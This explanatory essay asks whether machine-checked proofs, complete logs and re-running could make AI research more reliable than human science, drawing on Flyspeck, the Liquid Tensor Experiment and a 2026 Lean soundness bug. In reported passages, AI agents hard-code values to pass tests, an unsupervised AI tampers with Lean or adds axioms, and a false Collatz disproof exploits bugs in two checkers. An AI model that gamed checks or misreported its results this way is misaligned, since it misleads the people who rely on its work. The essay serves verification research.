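# Machine-checked proofs, complete records and re-running as ways AI research could correct errors better than human science

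## The argument that AI research could be more reliable than human science

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems now do a growing share of research. They prove theorems, write and run data analyses and, in some laboratories, choose the next experiment and control the robots that carry it out. Many are agents, meaning language models that use software tools and work through long tasks with little supervision. Agents make mistakes that can be hard to spot, because a language model writes up a false result as smoothly as a true one. *Toward Trustworthy Autonomous Science* (2026), a roadmap for research automation, lists this as one reason such work is difficult to verify.

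Some people who build AI research systems, or the tools that check their output, think AI research could become more reliable than human research because more of it could be checked. An AI system can write a proof in a language that a computer can check line by line, software can log every step the system takes, and another computer can cheaply repeat an analysis. Human scientists could do most of this too, but they seldom do because the work is tedious and earns little credit.

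The question has become practical because AI now produces so much research. In October 2026 the AI company OpenAI released more than 700 mathematics manuscripts written by its AI. Eigner, Süli and Hollós (2026) observed in *Trust, but verify, audit and attribute* that human referees could not read them all in any reasonable time. They expect software to do most of the checking, if the work is checked at all. A month later Levent Alpöge, who works at the AI company Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, a famous problem about the prime numbers. He supplied it as roughly 17 million lines of computer code, according to the Hindustan Times article *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*.

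### How human science finds errors

Before a journal publishes a paper, its editor asks a few specialists, called referees, to read it. They judge whether the argument is sound but seldom redo the work. After publication, other researchers find errors when they build on the result and something doesn't fit, or when they repeat the study and get a different answer. If the error is serious, the authors correct the paper or the journal retracts it, declaring that nobody should rely on it any longer. Each of these steps depends on someone having the time, the skill and a reason to do it.

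Finding an error in a proof can take years even when the whole argument is on the page. In 1879 the English mathematician Alfred Kempe published a proof of the four-colour theorem, which says that four colours are enough to colour any map so that no two regions with a common border have the same colour. Kempe set aside one region with five neighbours or fewer (every map has one), coloured the rest, and then freed a colour for the missing region by exchanging two colours along a chain of adjoining regions. This works with four neighbours, but with five he sometimes needed two exchanges. If the neighbours were blue, yellow, green and two reds, he exchanged red with yellow in one part of the map and red with green in another, to free red for the region in the middle. A blue-and-yellow chain and a blue-and-green chain stop the exchanges from spreading to the wrong neighbour. But these two chains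 can cross, and then one exchange can break the chain that the other relies on, leaving two adjoining regions both red.

Mathematicians accepted Alfred Kempe's 1879 proof of the four colour theorem until Percy Heawood published a flaw in it in 1890. Heawood saved enough of the method to prove that five colours are enough for any map. Nobody had a correct proof for four until 1976, when Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken produced one with the help of a computer. Because the theorem is true, no map could have contradicted Kempe's result, and other mathematicians could have used it for a century without running into trouble, so only someone who went back over the argument could find the gap.

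Vladimir Voevodsky, a winner of the Fields Medal, found that a key lemma in one of his own papers was false. Groups of mathematicians had studied the paper in seminars from 1993 onwards without noticing. The mistake surfaced in 1999–2000, when Voevodsky lectured on the material and a colleague, Pierre Deligne, took notes and checked every step. Nautilus reports that Voevodsky was troubled by his record of two errors in about 60 papers, although it was a good one. He explained that a technical argument by a trusted author "is hardly ever checked in detail" if it resembles arguments already accepted. He became an advocate of checking by computer because he believed, Quanta Magazine (2015) reported, that some branches of mathematics had become too abstract for people to check reliably.

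In the laboratory sciences, the problem has more to do with rewards. Ross King, a pioneer of robot laboratories, writes that few biomedical findings are ever directly retested. Such work is hard to fund and publish, it can provoke hostility from the original researchers, and careers depend on new discoveries. In *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, King (2026) concludes that human scientists will never experimentally confirm more than a small fraction of the published literature, and that only automation could feasibly raise that fraction much. The claim about automation is harder to accept than the first, since funders and journals could change what they reward.

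### The argument in premises

Put in order, the optimistic argument runs like this:

1. AI systems can put research into forms that a machine can check.
2. Software can record everything an AI agent does while it works.
3. Other people, or other agents, can re-run the recorded work at little cost.
4. The program that does the checking does not tire and has no career at stake.
5. So AI research should contain fewer errors than human science, and people should find the remaining ones sooner.

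Different people have argued for different steps.

The idea of machine-checkable form comes mainly from mathematics. Hales, in *Formal Proof* (2008), described a formal proof as one that supplies every logical step between the axioms of mathematics and the conclusion, with no appeal to intuition. These proofs have so many steps that mathematicians write them with a proof assistant, a program such as Lean, Rocq, Isabelle or HOL Light. A small core of the program's code, called the kernel, makes the final check of every step. Hales's own motive was to know how he could ever trust a result like Frederick Almgren's theorem on higher-dimensional soap bubbles, whose 1,728-page proof he thought he would be very fortunate to work through in a year. The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* describes a general "trust bottleneck" in which no mathematician can verify every result that new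 work depends on, so mathematicians rely on authors they know and journals they trust.

Leonardo de Moura, the creator of the proof assistant Lean, argues in *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?* (2026) that human review cannot keep up with code that AI produces, and that testing is a poor substitute. His example is a compiler, a program that translates code into machine instructions, which AI agents wrote in two weeks. It contains values hard-coded to satisfy its tests, and he expects it to fail on other inputs. He argues that any fixed set of tests invites this, whereas a proof covers every possible input and "cannot be gamed".

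The mathematician Terence Tao is more guarded. In a February 2026 post, he agreed that a Lean proof, used correctly, can give "extremely high confidence", but added that a Lean certificate from an AI working without expert supervision can be worthless. The AI may have added axioms or tampered with the way Lean processes the file, or the formal statement may differ subtly from the result people care about, so that the proof succeeds on a technicality. Tao's view is compatible with de Moura's, because an AI that cannot get a false theorem past a sound kernel can still prove a different theorem from the one it announces.

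One argument for AI research is that it could keep complete records, while human records are poor. King compares published laboratory protocols to cooking recipes. An instruction to incubate yeast "overnight", for example, might mean 12, 16 or 24 hours. A machine can store exact times, temperatures and instrument settings, and it can keep the failed and inconclusive experiments that journals tend to leave out. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) uses the phrase "intrinsic auditability" for the idea that a laboratory could keep an agent's reasoning traces, intermediate data and code, at least for a time, and auditors could search them for incompetence or fraud. *Integrating AI Coding Agents Into Scientific Research* (2026) advises researchers to publish the timestamped history of their prompts with the version history of their code, so that later readers can work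 out why an agent made a given choice. *The Age of AI Agents Demands A New Scientific Paradigm* (2026) proposes building logging into the research tools themselves, so that researchers don't have to do it.

All of these are recommendations or possibilities. *Toward Trustworthy Autonomous Science* describes full provenance, the record of which data, code, tools and settings produced a result, as a research goal, and says that verification mechanisms are not yet standard in automated work. There is good evidence that software can record nearly everything an agent does, but much less that it usually does.

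Some evidence suggests that AI could make research easier to re-run. *AIPOCH Open-Science* (2026), which presents a workbench for AI-assisted research, cites studies in which the coding agents Claude Code and Codex reproduced many social-science findings when they had adequate materials. That condition is hard to meet. *AIPOCH Open-Science* also cites a large study of biomedical notebooks, files that combine code with its results, in which many failed to run because software was missing or the computing environment had changed. *Agentic Economies* points out that replicating theoretical or computational research needs no further physical resources, so people could in principle recheck the existing literature and remove findings that fail. Replicating experiments on cell cultures or patients would still need physical resources.

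The last argument is that machines can check work without tiring. King notes that laboratory robots work through the night and record their actions automatically. The Hindustan Times article describes Lean's proof-checker as "formalistic, hyper-literal and remorseless", and presents these as good qualities in a referee. Programmers have also written several versions of this checker, called the kernel, in different programming languages. According to a set of slides (Lean, 2026), a disagreement between two versions exposes bugs that neither would catch alone. De Moura wants the checking tool to be open source and outside any one vendor's control, because a company that sells both the AI and its verifier has a conflict of interest.

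He is right to worry. Career incentives don't affect a proof-checking kernel, but the company that runs it has customers and investors, and its staff choose which statement to formalise, which runs to log and when to make an announcement. Much so-called automated checking is also one language model reading another's work. Eigner and colleagues warn that agreement between models is no evidence that either understood the claim, since two models that misread it in the same way will agree.

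Even if all four premises hold, the conclusion does not quite follow. Checks reduce errors in the published literature only if someone runs them before publication and holds back the results that fail. A lower error rate can also still mean more errors in total, since a laboratory that publishes ten times as many results at half the error rate adds five times as many wrong results to the literature. King also warns that an AI system can examine millions of variables and subgroups, and that without correction some of them are bound to look significant by chance. Complete records would help a great deal here, because a reader could count how many analyses the system tried before it reported one, which human papers rarely allow.

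### Claim, artefact and verdict

The argument also has an unstated premise, that the machine checks the same thing the researcher asserts. Eigner and colleagues write that every check involves a claim, an artefact and a verdict. The claim is what the author asserts, in words, formulas or tables. The artefact is what somebody runs, such as a formal statement, a script or a simulation model. The verdict is the tool's output, such as "proof accepted" or a p-value below 0.05.

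A newspaper story that Hales repeats shows how a verdict can match the artefact but not the claim. A library fined a reader US$40 trillion for an overdue book because its system had used the barcode number as the amount of the fine. The claim, what the library meant to assert, was that the reader owed some small sum. The artefact was the entry in the library's records, with the barcode number where the sum should have been. The verdict was the bill. The program billed exactly the amount on record, but no part of it compared that amount with the fine the library meant to charge. The mistake was obvious because the total was absurd. If the entry had been two dollars instead of one, the bill would have looked ordinary and the reader would probably have paid.

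Scientific software works the same way. A good tool gives a trustworthy verdict on an artefact, such as a script, but does not check that the artefact matches the claim. For example, a paper may report that its analysis included all patients when the script drops some of them. *AI for Auto-Research* (2026) describes a similar problem in programming, where AI-generated code runs without errors but implements the wrong algorithm. Better records do not remove the problem. According to *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems that do research, re-running confirms that the recorded configuration still executes, but not that it is the configuration the agent described in its write-up, or that the agent computed its score on the data it named.

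A record does give a person somewhere to look. Eigner and colleagues propose translating each artefact literally back into an ordinary sentence and comparing that sentence with the claim. If the sentence is "the code checks the identity for a=2, b=3 only" and the paper asserts the identity in general, the mismatch is plain. They hold that some comparisons need a human, because an ambiguous claim has no correct translation until its author says which reading was meant.

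Some questions remain open even when the claim and the artefact match perfectly. De Moura asks who decides what "correct" means for a medical device or a voting system, and concedes that a formal description of the requirements makes the choice visible but doesn't settle it. Alex Kontorovich, a mathematician at Rutgers University, told the Simons Foundation that journals judge whether a result is correct and whether it is interesting. Lean checks only correctness, so it will certify a result as uninteresting as 17 plus 18 equals 35.

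### Reproduction, robustness check and replication

Outside mathematics, checking a result mostly means doing something again, and that can be any of three different activities. In an invented example, a clinic sends a text-message reminder to 200 patients and none to another 200. Of the patients sent a reminder, 150 (75 per cent) attend their appointment, compared with 130 (65 per cent) of the others. The clinic publishes a gain of 10 percentage points with a p-value of about 0.03, which means that if reminders made no difference, a gap at least this large would turn up by chance in about 3 such trials out of 100.

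A **reproduction** runs the same analysis on the same 400 records. If the script returns 150 and 130, it confirms the published numbers. If it returns 150 and 140, somebody mistyped a figure or published the wrong version of the script.

A **robustness check** analyses the same 400 records in another reasonable way. Suppose 40 patients, 20 in each group, moved their appointments, and a different analyst would have left them out. Of the remaining patients, 133 out of 180 attended with the reminder and 120 out of 180 without it. The gain falls to 7 points and the p-value rises to 0.13. Every number in the paper was accurate, but whether the result was statistically significant depended on whether those 40 patients were included.

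A replication collects new data. A second clinic enrols 1,000 patients, and 355 of the 500 who get a reminder attend, compared with 345 of the 500 who don't. Chance could easily produce that gain of 2 percentage points. Either the first clinic's result was due to chance, or something about its patients made reminders work better there.

Terms differ between fields. King, for instance, uses "reproducible" only for results that hold when the operator, laboratory or materials change, which is close to replication as defined here.

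If the clinic's script counts everyone who did not cancel as "attending", including people who failed to turn up, a reproduction will still return 150 and 130 every time. The robustness check uses the same faulty column, and the replication will repeat the error if the second clinic uses the same script. King points out that a robot can repeat a systematic error with exceptional precision, and that a software fault shared by several laboratories can lead them all to the same false result. He therefore asks for independent tests that vary the equipment, the implementation and the place.

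Replication also takes far more time and money than reproduction. With the data and the script, an agent could do the reproduction in seconds and try dozens of alternative analyses in an afternoon. The replication needs 1,000 patients and several months, and AI does not lower the cost of enrolling patients. So the premise that re-running takes little time and money holds for reproduction and robustness checks, but for replication only where the experiment is itself a computation, as in much machine-learning research.

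The cases test the argument in fields that use different checks. In mathematics, the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture on the packing of spheres, and a false disproof of the Collatz conjecture, test how far anyone can rely on a proof checker's verdict. OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow tests whether the artefact matches the claim. The 2026 manuscripts and Alpöge's proof raise the same question at a scale where nobody can read the text. The verified operating system xv6 extends the argument to software, which has to run on real machines. Social science has results from both re-running and repeating published studies, machine-learning research tests complete records, and robot laboratories test what a log can establish about physical events. In each case it matters which errors the check caught, which it let through, and who had to judge.

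## How a proof assistant settled the Kepler conjecture

In 1611 the astronomer Johannes Kepler asserted that no arrangement of equal balls fills space more densely than the pyramid in which people stack cannonballs. Those balls take up π/√18 of the space, or about 74 per cent. This claim, the Kepler conjecture, is hard to prove because it covers every arrangement of infinitely many balls, including irregular ones. It also has a history of false proofs. Wu-Yi Hsiang, a professor at Berkeley, claimed a proof around 1990, but the mathematician Thomas Hales published counterexamples to his work, and the dispute lasted several years.

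In August 1998 Hales and Samuel Ferguson announced their own proof. They reduced the problem to a single ball and its near neighbours by dividing space into cells, then used computers to rule out every arrangement of neighbours that could beat Kepler's. The proof consisted of a long text and three large pieces of computer code. A panel of twelve referees worked on it for years until they were exhausted and quit, according to *The Formal Proof of the Kepler Conjecture* (Hales, 2024).

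*A formal proof of the Kepler conjecture* (Hales, Adams and colleagues, 2015) cites Jeffrey Lagarias's account of the review, in which the referees checked many individual assertions, found them essentially correct every time and became strongly convinced that the approach was sound. But nobody could reliably check every step by hand. The full proof appeared only in 2006, without complete certification, and the editors of the *Annals of Mathematics* issued a policy that the journal might not check the computer part of such proofs line by line.

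By then Hales had started a project to verify the proof without relying on referees. He announced it in January 2003 as Flyspeck, a name built on the initials of "Formal Proof of Kepler". He aimed to write out the whole proof, including the programs, in a form that a proof assistant could check.

### How a proof assistant checks a proof

Flyspeck mainly used the proof assistant HOL Light, but Lean is easier to read and rests on the same idea. This Lean code proves that the sum of two even numbers is even:

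```
def IsEven (n : Nat) : Prop := ∃ k, n = 2 * k

theorem sum_of_evens (m n : Nat) (hm : IsEven m) (hn : IsEven n) :
    IsEven (m + n) := by
  obtain ⟨a, ha⟩ := hm
  obtain ⟨b, hb⟩ := hn
  exact ⟨a + b, by rw [ha, hb, Nat.mul_add]⟩
```

The first line defines a number n as even if there is a whole number k with n = 2k. `Nat` means the whole numbers from 0 upwards, `Prop` means a statement that can be true or false, and `∃` means "there exists".

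The next two lines state the theorem. They introduce two numbers, m and n, and two assumptions, `hm` (m is even) and `hn` (n is even). The claim that m + n is even comes after the last colon, on its own line. `:= by` marks the start of the proof.

The first assumption is that m is even, so the proof begins by extracting from it a number a and the fact `ha` that m = 2a. The next line does the same for n, with a number b and the fact `hb` that n = 2b.

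To show that m + n is even, the author now has to supply a number and show that m + n is twice that number. The last line supplies a + b. The command `rw`, short for "rewrite", replaces m with 2a and n with 2b. It then applies `Nat.mul_add`, a rule from Lean's library that turns 2(a + b) into 2a + 2b. Both sides of the equation are now identical, which finishes the proof. If m is 6 and n is 10, then a is 3, b is 5 and the number supplied is 8.

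The last three lines are the proof script, the instructions for building the proof. When Lean runs the script, it produces a proof object, in which every step names the rule, definition or earlier theorem that justifies it. Lean's logic treats a statement as a type, roughly a kind of set, and a proof of the statement as a member of that type. The kernel works out the proof object's type, and Lean accepts the theorem if that type matches the statement. If the author had typed `a * b` instead of `a + b`, the rewriting would have failed, because 2a + 2b does not in general equal 2ab, and Lean would have reported an error.

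A reader can then check what the proof assumes by running the Lean command `#print axioms` followed by the theorem's name. It lists every axiom that the proof uses, directly or through the library. Ordinary Lean proofs need at most three standard axioms. An author who cannot yet prove a step may write `sorry` in its place, and Lean will accept the file with a warning, which lets people plan a long proof before they fill it in. Any theorem that depends on the gap then has `sorryAx` in its list of axioms.

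*From Lecture Notes to Lean* (2026) describes how AI agents formalised a probability textbook. It treats successful compilation, the absence of `sorry` and a controlled list of axioms as essential but not sufficient. In the example above, for instance, if somebody typed 1 instead of 2 in the definition, every number would count as even and the same proof would still pass.

### What Flyspeck proved

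HOL Light's kernel has a few hundred lines of code, ten rules of inference and three axioms. The rest of the program can create a theorem only through the kernel, which carries out each step as the proof script runs and does not normally store a proof object.

The team kept the statement of the conjecture as simple as it could. The formal version represents a packing by the set of its balls' centres, with every ball of radius 1, so that any two centres lie at least 2 apart. It asserts that for every packing there is a number c such that, for every r of at least 1, a sphere of radius r contains at most

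πr³/√18 + cr²

centres. The sphere has r³ times the volume of one ball, so dividing by r³ gives the density. The first term becomes π/√18, Kepler's 74 per cent, and the second becomes c/r, which allows for balls at the edge and shrinks to nothing as the sphere grows.

Hales rewrote much of the proof for machine checking. In 2007 Christian Marchal found a simpler way to divide space into cells, and Hales adopted it, which made the text much shorter but the computer calculations longer. The new proof reduces the problem to an inequality about the balls near a central one. Each ball that touches the central ball counts as 1, and the count falls steadily with distance, reaching 0 when the two centres are 2.52 radii apart. The inequality states that the total never exceeds 12. In the cannonball pyramid every ball touches twelve others, so the total is exactly 12.

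Each possible exception to this inequality corresponds to a network of points and lines. A program listed 18,762 such networks, and the rest of the proof eliminates them one at a time. The proof also relies on nearly a thousand inequalities between nonlinear functions, such as arctangents, in up to six variables. The team checked these by dividing the range of each variable into small intervals and bounding the functions on every piece, doing all the arithmetic inside the logic of HOL Light.

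Centres in Munich, Hanoi and Pittsburgh shared the work with independent contributors. Hales puts the effort at about 20 work years and half a million lines of code. The main argument takes about five hours to check on a laptop. Checking the inequalities took about 5,000 processor-hours on Microsoft's cloud in July and August 2014, and a second run at Radboud University that October used about 9,370 processor-hours and gave identical results. The official account appeared in a journal in 2017, nineteen years after the first announcement. By then an anonymous referee had also checked every part of the proof, this time by running it.

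Hales and colleagues report that they corrected hundreds of small errors during the work. *A revision of the proof of the Kepler conjecture* (2009) corrects the most serious error, which was in what they call the main estimate, the most technically demanding part of the original text. They also found a bug in the original program that listed the networks. The faulty code never ran in the 1998 proof, so it did no harm there, but it caused an early draft of the new proof to miss two networks.

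Flyspeck established that Kepler was right, but it did not verify the proof that the twelve referees read. Hales and colleagues formalised a different proof, so they say they cannot call the original proof or its programs free of errors.

### Why the finder of a proof need not be trusted

One of the Flyspeck calculations shows how checking can be much easier than finding. To eliminate the networks, the team had to show that each of 43,078 systems of linear inequalities has no solution. Hales and colleagues give a small example:

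x − 1.42y ≤ 3.15, x + y ≤ 6, x ≥ 5, y ≥ 0

Multiplying the second inequality by 1.42 and adding it to the first cancels the y terms and leaves 2.42x ≤ 11.67, so x must be less than 4.83. But x must also be at least 5, so no solution exists.

Finding the multiplier is the hard part. The real systems are far larger and need many multipliers, so the team had ordinary, unverified software search for them. HOL Light then did only the multiplying and adding. If the software had proposed a wrong multiplier, the y terms would not have cancelled and HOL Light would not have produced a theorem, so the team did not need to know whether the search program had bugs. The team handled the curved inequalities in the same way, searching informally first and then formally checking what the search found.

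The main theorem follows from a list of lemmas, and Hales writes that a formal proof of any of them advances the project "no matter where, how, or by whom it is produced". A collaborator in Hanoi whom he had never met could contribute a lemma, and Hales could check it by running the file, without having to judge that person's ability.

A language model is an extreme case of an untrusted contributor, but a sound kernel will reject any faulty step in its proofs. *Automatic Textbook Formalization* (Gloeckle, Rammal and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which AI agents put a graduate combinatorics textbook into Lean. Only about 3,500 of nearly 30,000 agent runs produced work that entered the shared code. The others gave up, ran out of time or produced work that reviewing agents turned down. A human collaborator who failed this often would be intolerable, but here the failures used computing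 time without making the accepted proofs less reliable.

### What people still had to check

With Flyspeck, people no longer had to follow the reasoning, but they still had to check its inputs and outputs. According to Mark Adams, who audited the project, an auditor runs the scripts to check that they produce the theorem, reads the definitions to check that the theorem means what mathematicians mean by the Kepler conjecture, looks for unapproved axioms and examines the proof assistant itself. Adams holds that the auditor "must assume malicious intent", because a dishonest user might exploit a flaw to finish on time. That was an unusual attitude towards a team of mathematicians, but it suits AI systems that can try thousands of approaches and have no reputation to lose.

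The team made the audit easier in two ways. It proved elementary facts about its own definitions so that readers could see that the symbols had their usual meanings. For example, it proved that squaring the square root of a non-negative number gives back the number. It also recorded the steps of the main argument and replayed them in another proof assistant, HOL Zero.

The proof has half a million lines of checked code, and Hales calls one hand-translated statement its weakest link. The team had classified the networks in a different proof assistant, Isabelle, and no tool could transfer the result to HOL Light. Somebody translated the statement instead, and the HOL Light proof uses it as an assumption. Hales and colleagues thought an error was most likely there, but they consider the risk small because the translation involved only copying and no mathematical reasoning.

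### An author who wanted the check

Hales turned to a proof assistant because his referees could not finish checking his proof. Peter Scholze, a mathematician at the University of Bonn, did so because he was unsure of his own theorem. He and Dustin Clausen were replacing topological spaces, a basic notion of modern mathematics, with new objects called condensed sets. The theorem determined whether their approach would work for analysis with the real numbers. Quanta Magazine's *Proof Assistant Makes Jump to Big-League Math* (2021) reports that Scholze worked out the proof in his head over one week in July 2019 and was not sure afterwards that it was correct.

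In December 2020 Scholze published a challenge, *Liquid tensor experiment*, which asked for a formal proof of the theorem. He thought it might be his most important theorem, so being 99.9 per cent sure was not enough. Study groups around the world had read his work on condensed sets, but all those he knew of had stopped before this proof, and he thought nobody else had dared to look at its details. Other mathematicians would use the theorem without checking its proof, so a mistake could go unnoticed. He also worried that he could persuade people to accept a flawed proof, because his proof of another conjecture had once satisfied some top mathematicians before it turned out to contain a fatal mistake.

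Johan Commelin, then a postdoctoral researcher at Freiburg, led the work in Lean. He had hesitated because he feared that after two years of effort other mathematicians would say they already knew the theorem, since Scholze had proved it. So he asked Scholze to say publicly that the check was important. Commelin split the proof into pieces and posted them on a discussion board, where volunteers picked the ones they could do. Scholze answered their questions throughout.

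By the end of May 2021 they had formalised the part that worried Scholze most, and it was correct. The Lean community's *Completion of the Liquid Tensor Experiment* (2022) announced the full theorem on 14 July 2022, a year and a half after the challenge, and named eighteen people who worked on the formalisation. Scholze told Quanta Magazine that the project had drastically changed his view of what proof assistants could do, and that he now saw no real obstacle to formalising anything in Lean.

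The project found no fatal error. It was valuable because it removed a doubt that ordinary refereeing would probably have left in place. It also depended on Scholze admitting the doubt and then spending months explaining his argument.

### Errors that formalising exposed

In October 2023 Tao (2023) reported that he had found a small mistake in one of his own papers while formalising it in Lean. One step used the expression

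½ log((n − 1)/(n − k − 1))

When n is 3 and k is 2, the denominator is 3 − 2 − 1 = 0, and the expression has no finite value. Tao found the problem because Lean required a proof that n − 3 is greater than 0, and he knew only that n is greater than 2, which allows n to be 3. The repair was easy and changed only some numerical constants, since the argument still worked for n of 8 or more and cruder methods could handle the smaller cases. A human reader who understood the idea of the proof would probably have missed the gap, because the idea was right.

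Formalisation exposed a more serious error in physics. The Standard Model of particle physics has one Higgs doublet, which is a pair of fields, and a popular extension adds a second. A potential in this extended model is stable if its energy cannot fall without limit. In 2006 Maniatis, von Manteuffel, Nachtmann and Nagel published a test for stability in a paper that became a standard reference. Twenty years later Joseph Tooby-Smith, a computer scientist at the University of Bath, began to formalise the paper, expecting a routine exercise. He had chosen it partly because he thought it unlikely to contain an error. In *Formalizing the stability of the two Higgs doublet model potential into Lean* (2026), Tooby-Smith reports that the 2006 paper's main theorem is false.

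The energy can be written as K·J₂ + K²·J₄, where K measures the overall strength of the fields, and J₂ and J₄ depend only on the fields' relative proportions. Three numbers, k₁, k₂ and k₃, describe these proportions. The 2006 test checks each set of proportions separately. It requires J₄ to be positive or, where J₄ is zero, J₂ not to be negative. This guarantees a lowest energy for each set of proportions, but stability requires a single lower bound on the energy that holds for all of them.

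Tooby-Smith's counterexample has J₂ = k₂ and J₄ = (1 − k₁)². When k₂ is negative, the lowest energy for given proportions is −k₂²/(4(1 − k₁)²). This is −1 for k₁ = 0.6 and k₂ = −0.8, and about −25 for k₁ = 0.98 and k₂ of about −0.2. As k₁ approaches 1 along the curve k₁² + k₂² = 1, the energy falls without limit. Lean has checked both that the potential passes the test and that it is unstable. Tooby-Smith also proved a corrected test, which requires a single constant to work for all proportions.

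He does not expect the error to affect many later results, because it concerns only borderline potentials and many physicists leave the quadratic term out of their stability calculations. He does worry about how many other physics papers would fail the same check, since this was one of the first anyone had tried to formalise. One paper is not enough to estimate an error rate, but he was not looking for a weak one and had expected this paper to be sound.

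He also wrote the formal proof largely without AI. Formalising it exposed both errors because every case had to be proved, whether by a person or an AI.

### The fall in cost

By Hales's figures, Flyspeck took about 20 work years to check a 300-page text and three programs. That averages about 17 working days per page. At an assumed round figure of US$100,000 per work year, each page would have cost nearly US$6,700.

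In 2026 Gloeckle and colleagues formalised a textbook of more than 500 pages in a week. Some agents wrote the formal statements with `sorry` in place of the proofs, others filled in the proofs, and others reviewed the results. The team estimates that the computing cost US$100,000, or about US$200 a page, assuming that the AI provider charged less for text the agents read repeatedly. Without that discount it would have cost US$430,000, or about US$860 a page. But about half of the text the agents read went to runs that the team's own technical problems cut short, and the team thinks that better organisation alone could cut the cost to between a third and a tenth.

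AI does not account for the whole difference. Flyspeck had to check three large programs as well as a written proof, which was new and which Hales kept revising. It also had to help build the libraries of basic geometry and analysis. The textbook's proofs were complete and polished, and the agents could draw on Lean's mathematical library, which has about 2.2 million lines of code. Gloeckle and colleagues estimate that human experts could have formalised the same book for a similar sum, perhaps somewhat more. If so, much of the fall in cost since Flyspeck came from better libraries and easier material, and AI has so far contributed mainly speed.

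Prices are also hard to compare. *LeanFlow* (2026), which tests a system for translating mathematics into Lean, ran all its experiments with OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on one month of a US$200 subscription, but a flat subscription price does not show how much the provider spent on computing.

The price per page also leaves out most of the human checking. Gloeckle and colleagues checked some key statements and definitions themselves, and accept that other translations may be unfaithful. During the project, their agents defined one complicated operation on tables of numbers in two different ways, both wrong. When a lemma happened to hold under the wrong definition, the agents proved it and moved on. The error was discovered only because other lemmas were false under that definition and could not be proved. A wrong definition that made every lemma easy to prove would not have been discovered this way.

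*EconCSLib* (2026) describes a larger project that used AI to formalise research papers on economics and computation. By July 2026 it covered 24 papers, 20 of them in full, in 986,391 lines of Lean, roughly twice the size of Flyspeck. Lean had checked the proofs, and a language model had judged that the formal statements matched the papers. The project had not yet had a person who can read Lean compare the statements with the papers, which it calls the expensive part.

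## Bugs in the checker and the false disproof of the Collatz conjecture

Hales and Scholze could rely on a kernel to check the individual steps of their proofs, and so can anyone who receives a proof from an AI system. But a kernel is a program and can have bugs. A soundness bug lets a checker accept a proof of something false. Several were found in Lean in the summer of 2026, and one of them allowed a false, machine-checked disproof of the Collatz conjecture.

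The Collatz conjecture, which is nearly a century old, says that any positive whole number will eventually reach 1 if you keep halving it when it is even and multiplying it by 3 and adding 1 when it is odd. Starting from 6, this gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1. Computers have tested an enormous number of cases without finding an exception, but nobody has proved that none exists.

### From the disproof to the fix

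On 25 July 2026 Ramana Kumar, a co-author of the proof checker Candle, published a Lean proof that the Collatz conjecture is false. He had used AI to help produce it. The proof contained no `sorry`, the word that marks a missing step, and Lean accepted it. A week-old version of nanoda, a separate checker for Lean proofs that Chris Bailey wrote in Rust, also accepted it.

On 28 July Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a small proof of `False`, Lean's name for a statement that can never be true, and reported the bug. Lean's developers pushed a fix one hour later and released a corrected version the same day. These details come from Leonardo de Moura's post-mortem, which skybrian quotes at length in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*.

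Accounts differ on whether Kumar knew about the bug when he published. *The Industrialization of Noise* (DeMillo and Lipton, 2026) counts the disproof among the invalid AI-generated proofs that Lean certified, as if an AI system had misled Kumar. A specialist in formal verification who later made a public bet about false Lean proofs says that Kumar had found the bug and used it to publicise his new company, which relies on Candle.

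The developers' texts support the second account. Their release note of 28 July, the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026), credits Kumar with discovering the bug and says he "demonstrated" that one proof could exploit both it and a bug in nanoda. So he very probably knew that his disproof was false. It is less clear how much of the exploit he designed and how much the AI model worked out. According to the post-mortem, Kumar could not rule out that the model had seen a public report of the nanoda bug.

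### How one false theorem proves every other

Lean users often define new kinds of object, such as a family tree made of a person and a list of smaller family trees. The kernel has to check every such definition, because a badly formed one can introduce a contradiction. When a definition refers to itself inside another type, as the family tree does inside a list, the kernel generates a simpler auxiliary version. In some cases this version left out part of the original, which the kernel then never checked, so it could accept a definition it should have rejected.

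De Moura describes this as an implementation bug and says the theory behind Lean is unaffected. Lean's front end, which translates what people type, did make the missing check, so ordinary Lean code would not have triggered the bug.

One accepted contradiction is enough to prove anything. Suppose a checker accepts a proof that 0 = 1. Then it must also accept the statement "either 0 = 1 or the Collatz conjecture is false", because the first half holds. But it can also prove that 0 is not equal to 1, which rules out the first half and leaves only the second. So the conjecture is false. The same steps, with "true" in place of "false", prove that the conjecture is true. Lean expresses both arguments in two lines:

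```
theorem collatz_false (h : False) : ¬ Collatz := h.elim
theorem collatz_true (h : False) : Collatz := h.elim
```

`Collatz` stands for a formal statement of the conjecture and `¬` means "not". Each theorem assumes `h`, a proof of a contradiction, and `h.elim` applies the rule that anything follows from a contradiction. Both theorems are correct, and they are normally harmless because nobody can supply `h`, but the kernel bug made it possible to do so.

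An error in an ordinary paper damages that paper and whatever relies on it, but with a proof of `False`, Kumar could have "proved" or "disproved" any open conjecture in mathematics.

### Why a second checker accepted the disproof

People run two separately written checkers because the same bug is unlikely to be in both. Here the two programs had different bugs, and the disproof used both. Nanoda did check the spot that Lean's kernel missed, but it failed to verify a name in one kind of expression. The disproof took an expression that the old version of nanoda accepted and put it in the spot that Lean's kernel never inspected. Jeremy Chen had already reported the nanoda bug, and a fix was out a week before Gopinathan's report. The corrected version rejects the disproof.

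DeMillo and Lipton blame nanoda's failure on "shared architectural blind spots", but according to de Moura, nanoda's bug was unrelated to the one in the official kernel. Lean4lean, a checker written in Lean itself, is a better example of a shared weakness. It had the same bug as the official kernel because its programmers had ported that part of the official code.

Independent checkers protect well against accidental errors. Suppose, for illustration, that each of two checkers has a bug that lets a careless proof through once in 10,000 times. If the bugs are unrelated, a careless proof gets past both checkers about once in 100 million times. But someone who knows about both bugs can write one proof that exploits them and submit only that. The second checker still helps, because finding two compatible bugs is harder than finding one, but multiplying the two probabilities no longer gives the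 chance that a bad proof gets through.

De Moura concludes that checking with an independent kernel still works, provided that users keep both programs up to date. Updating helps only against bugs that somebody has already reported.

### The trusted base

The trusted base is everything that must be correct for a checker's verdict to be reliable. For a Lean theorem, it includes the kernel, the compiler that translated the kernel into machine instructions, the libraries the kernel uses and the computer that runs the kernel. It also includes the formal statement and its definitions.

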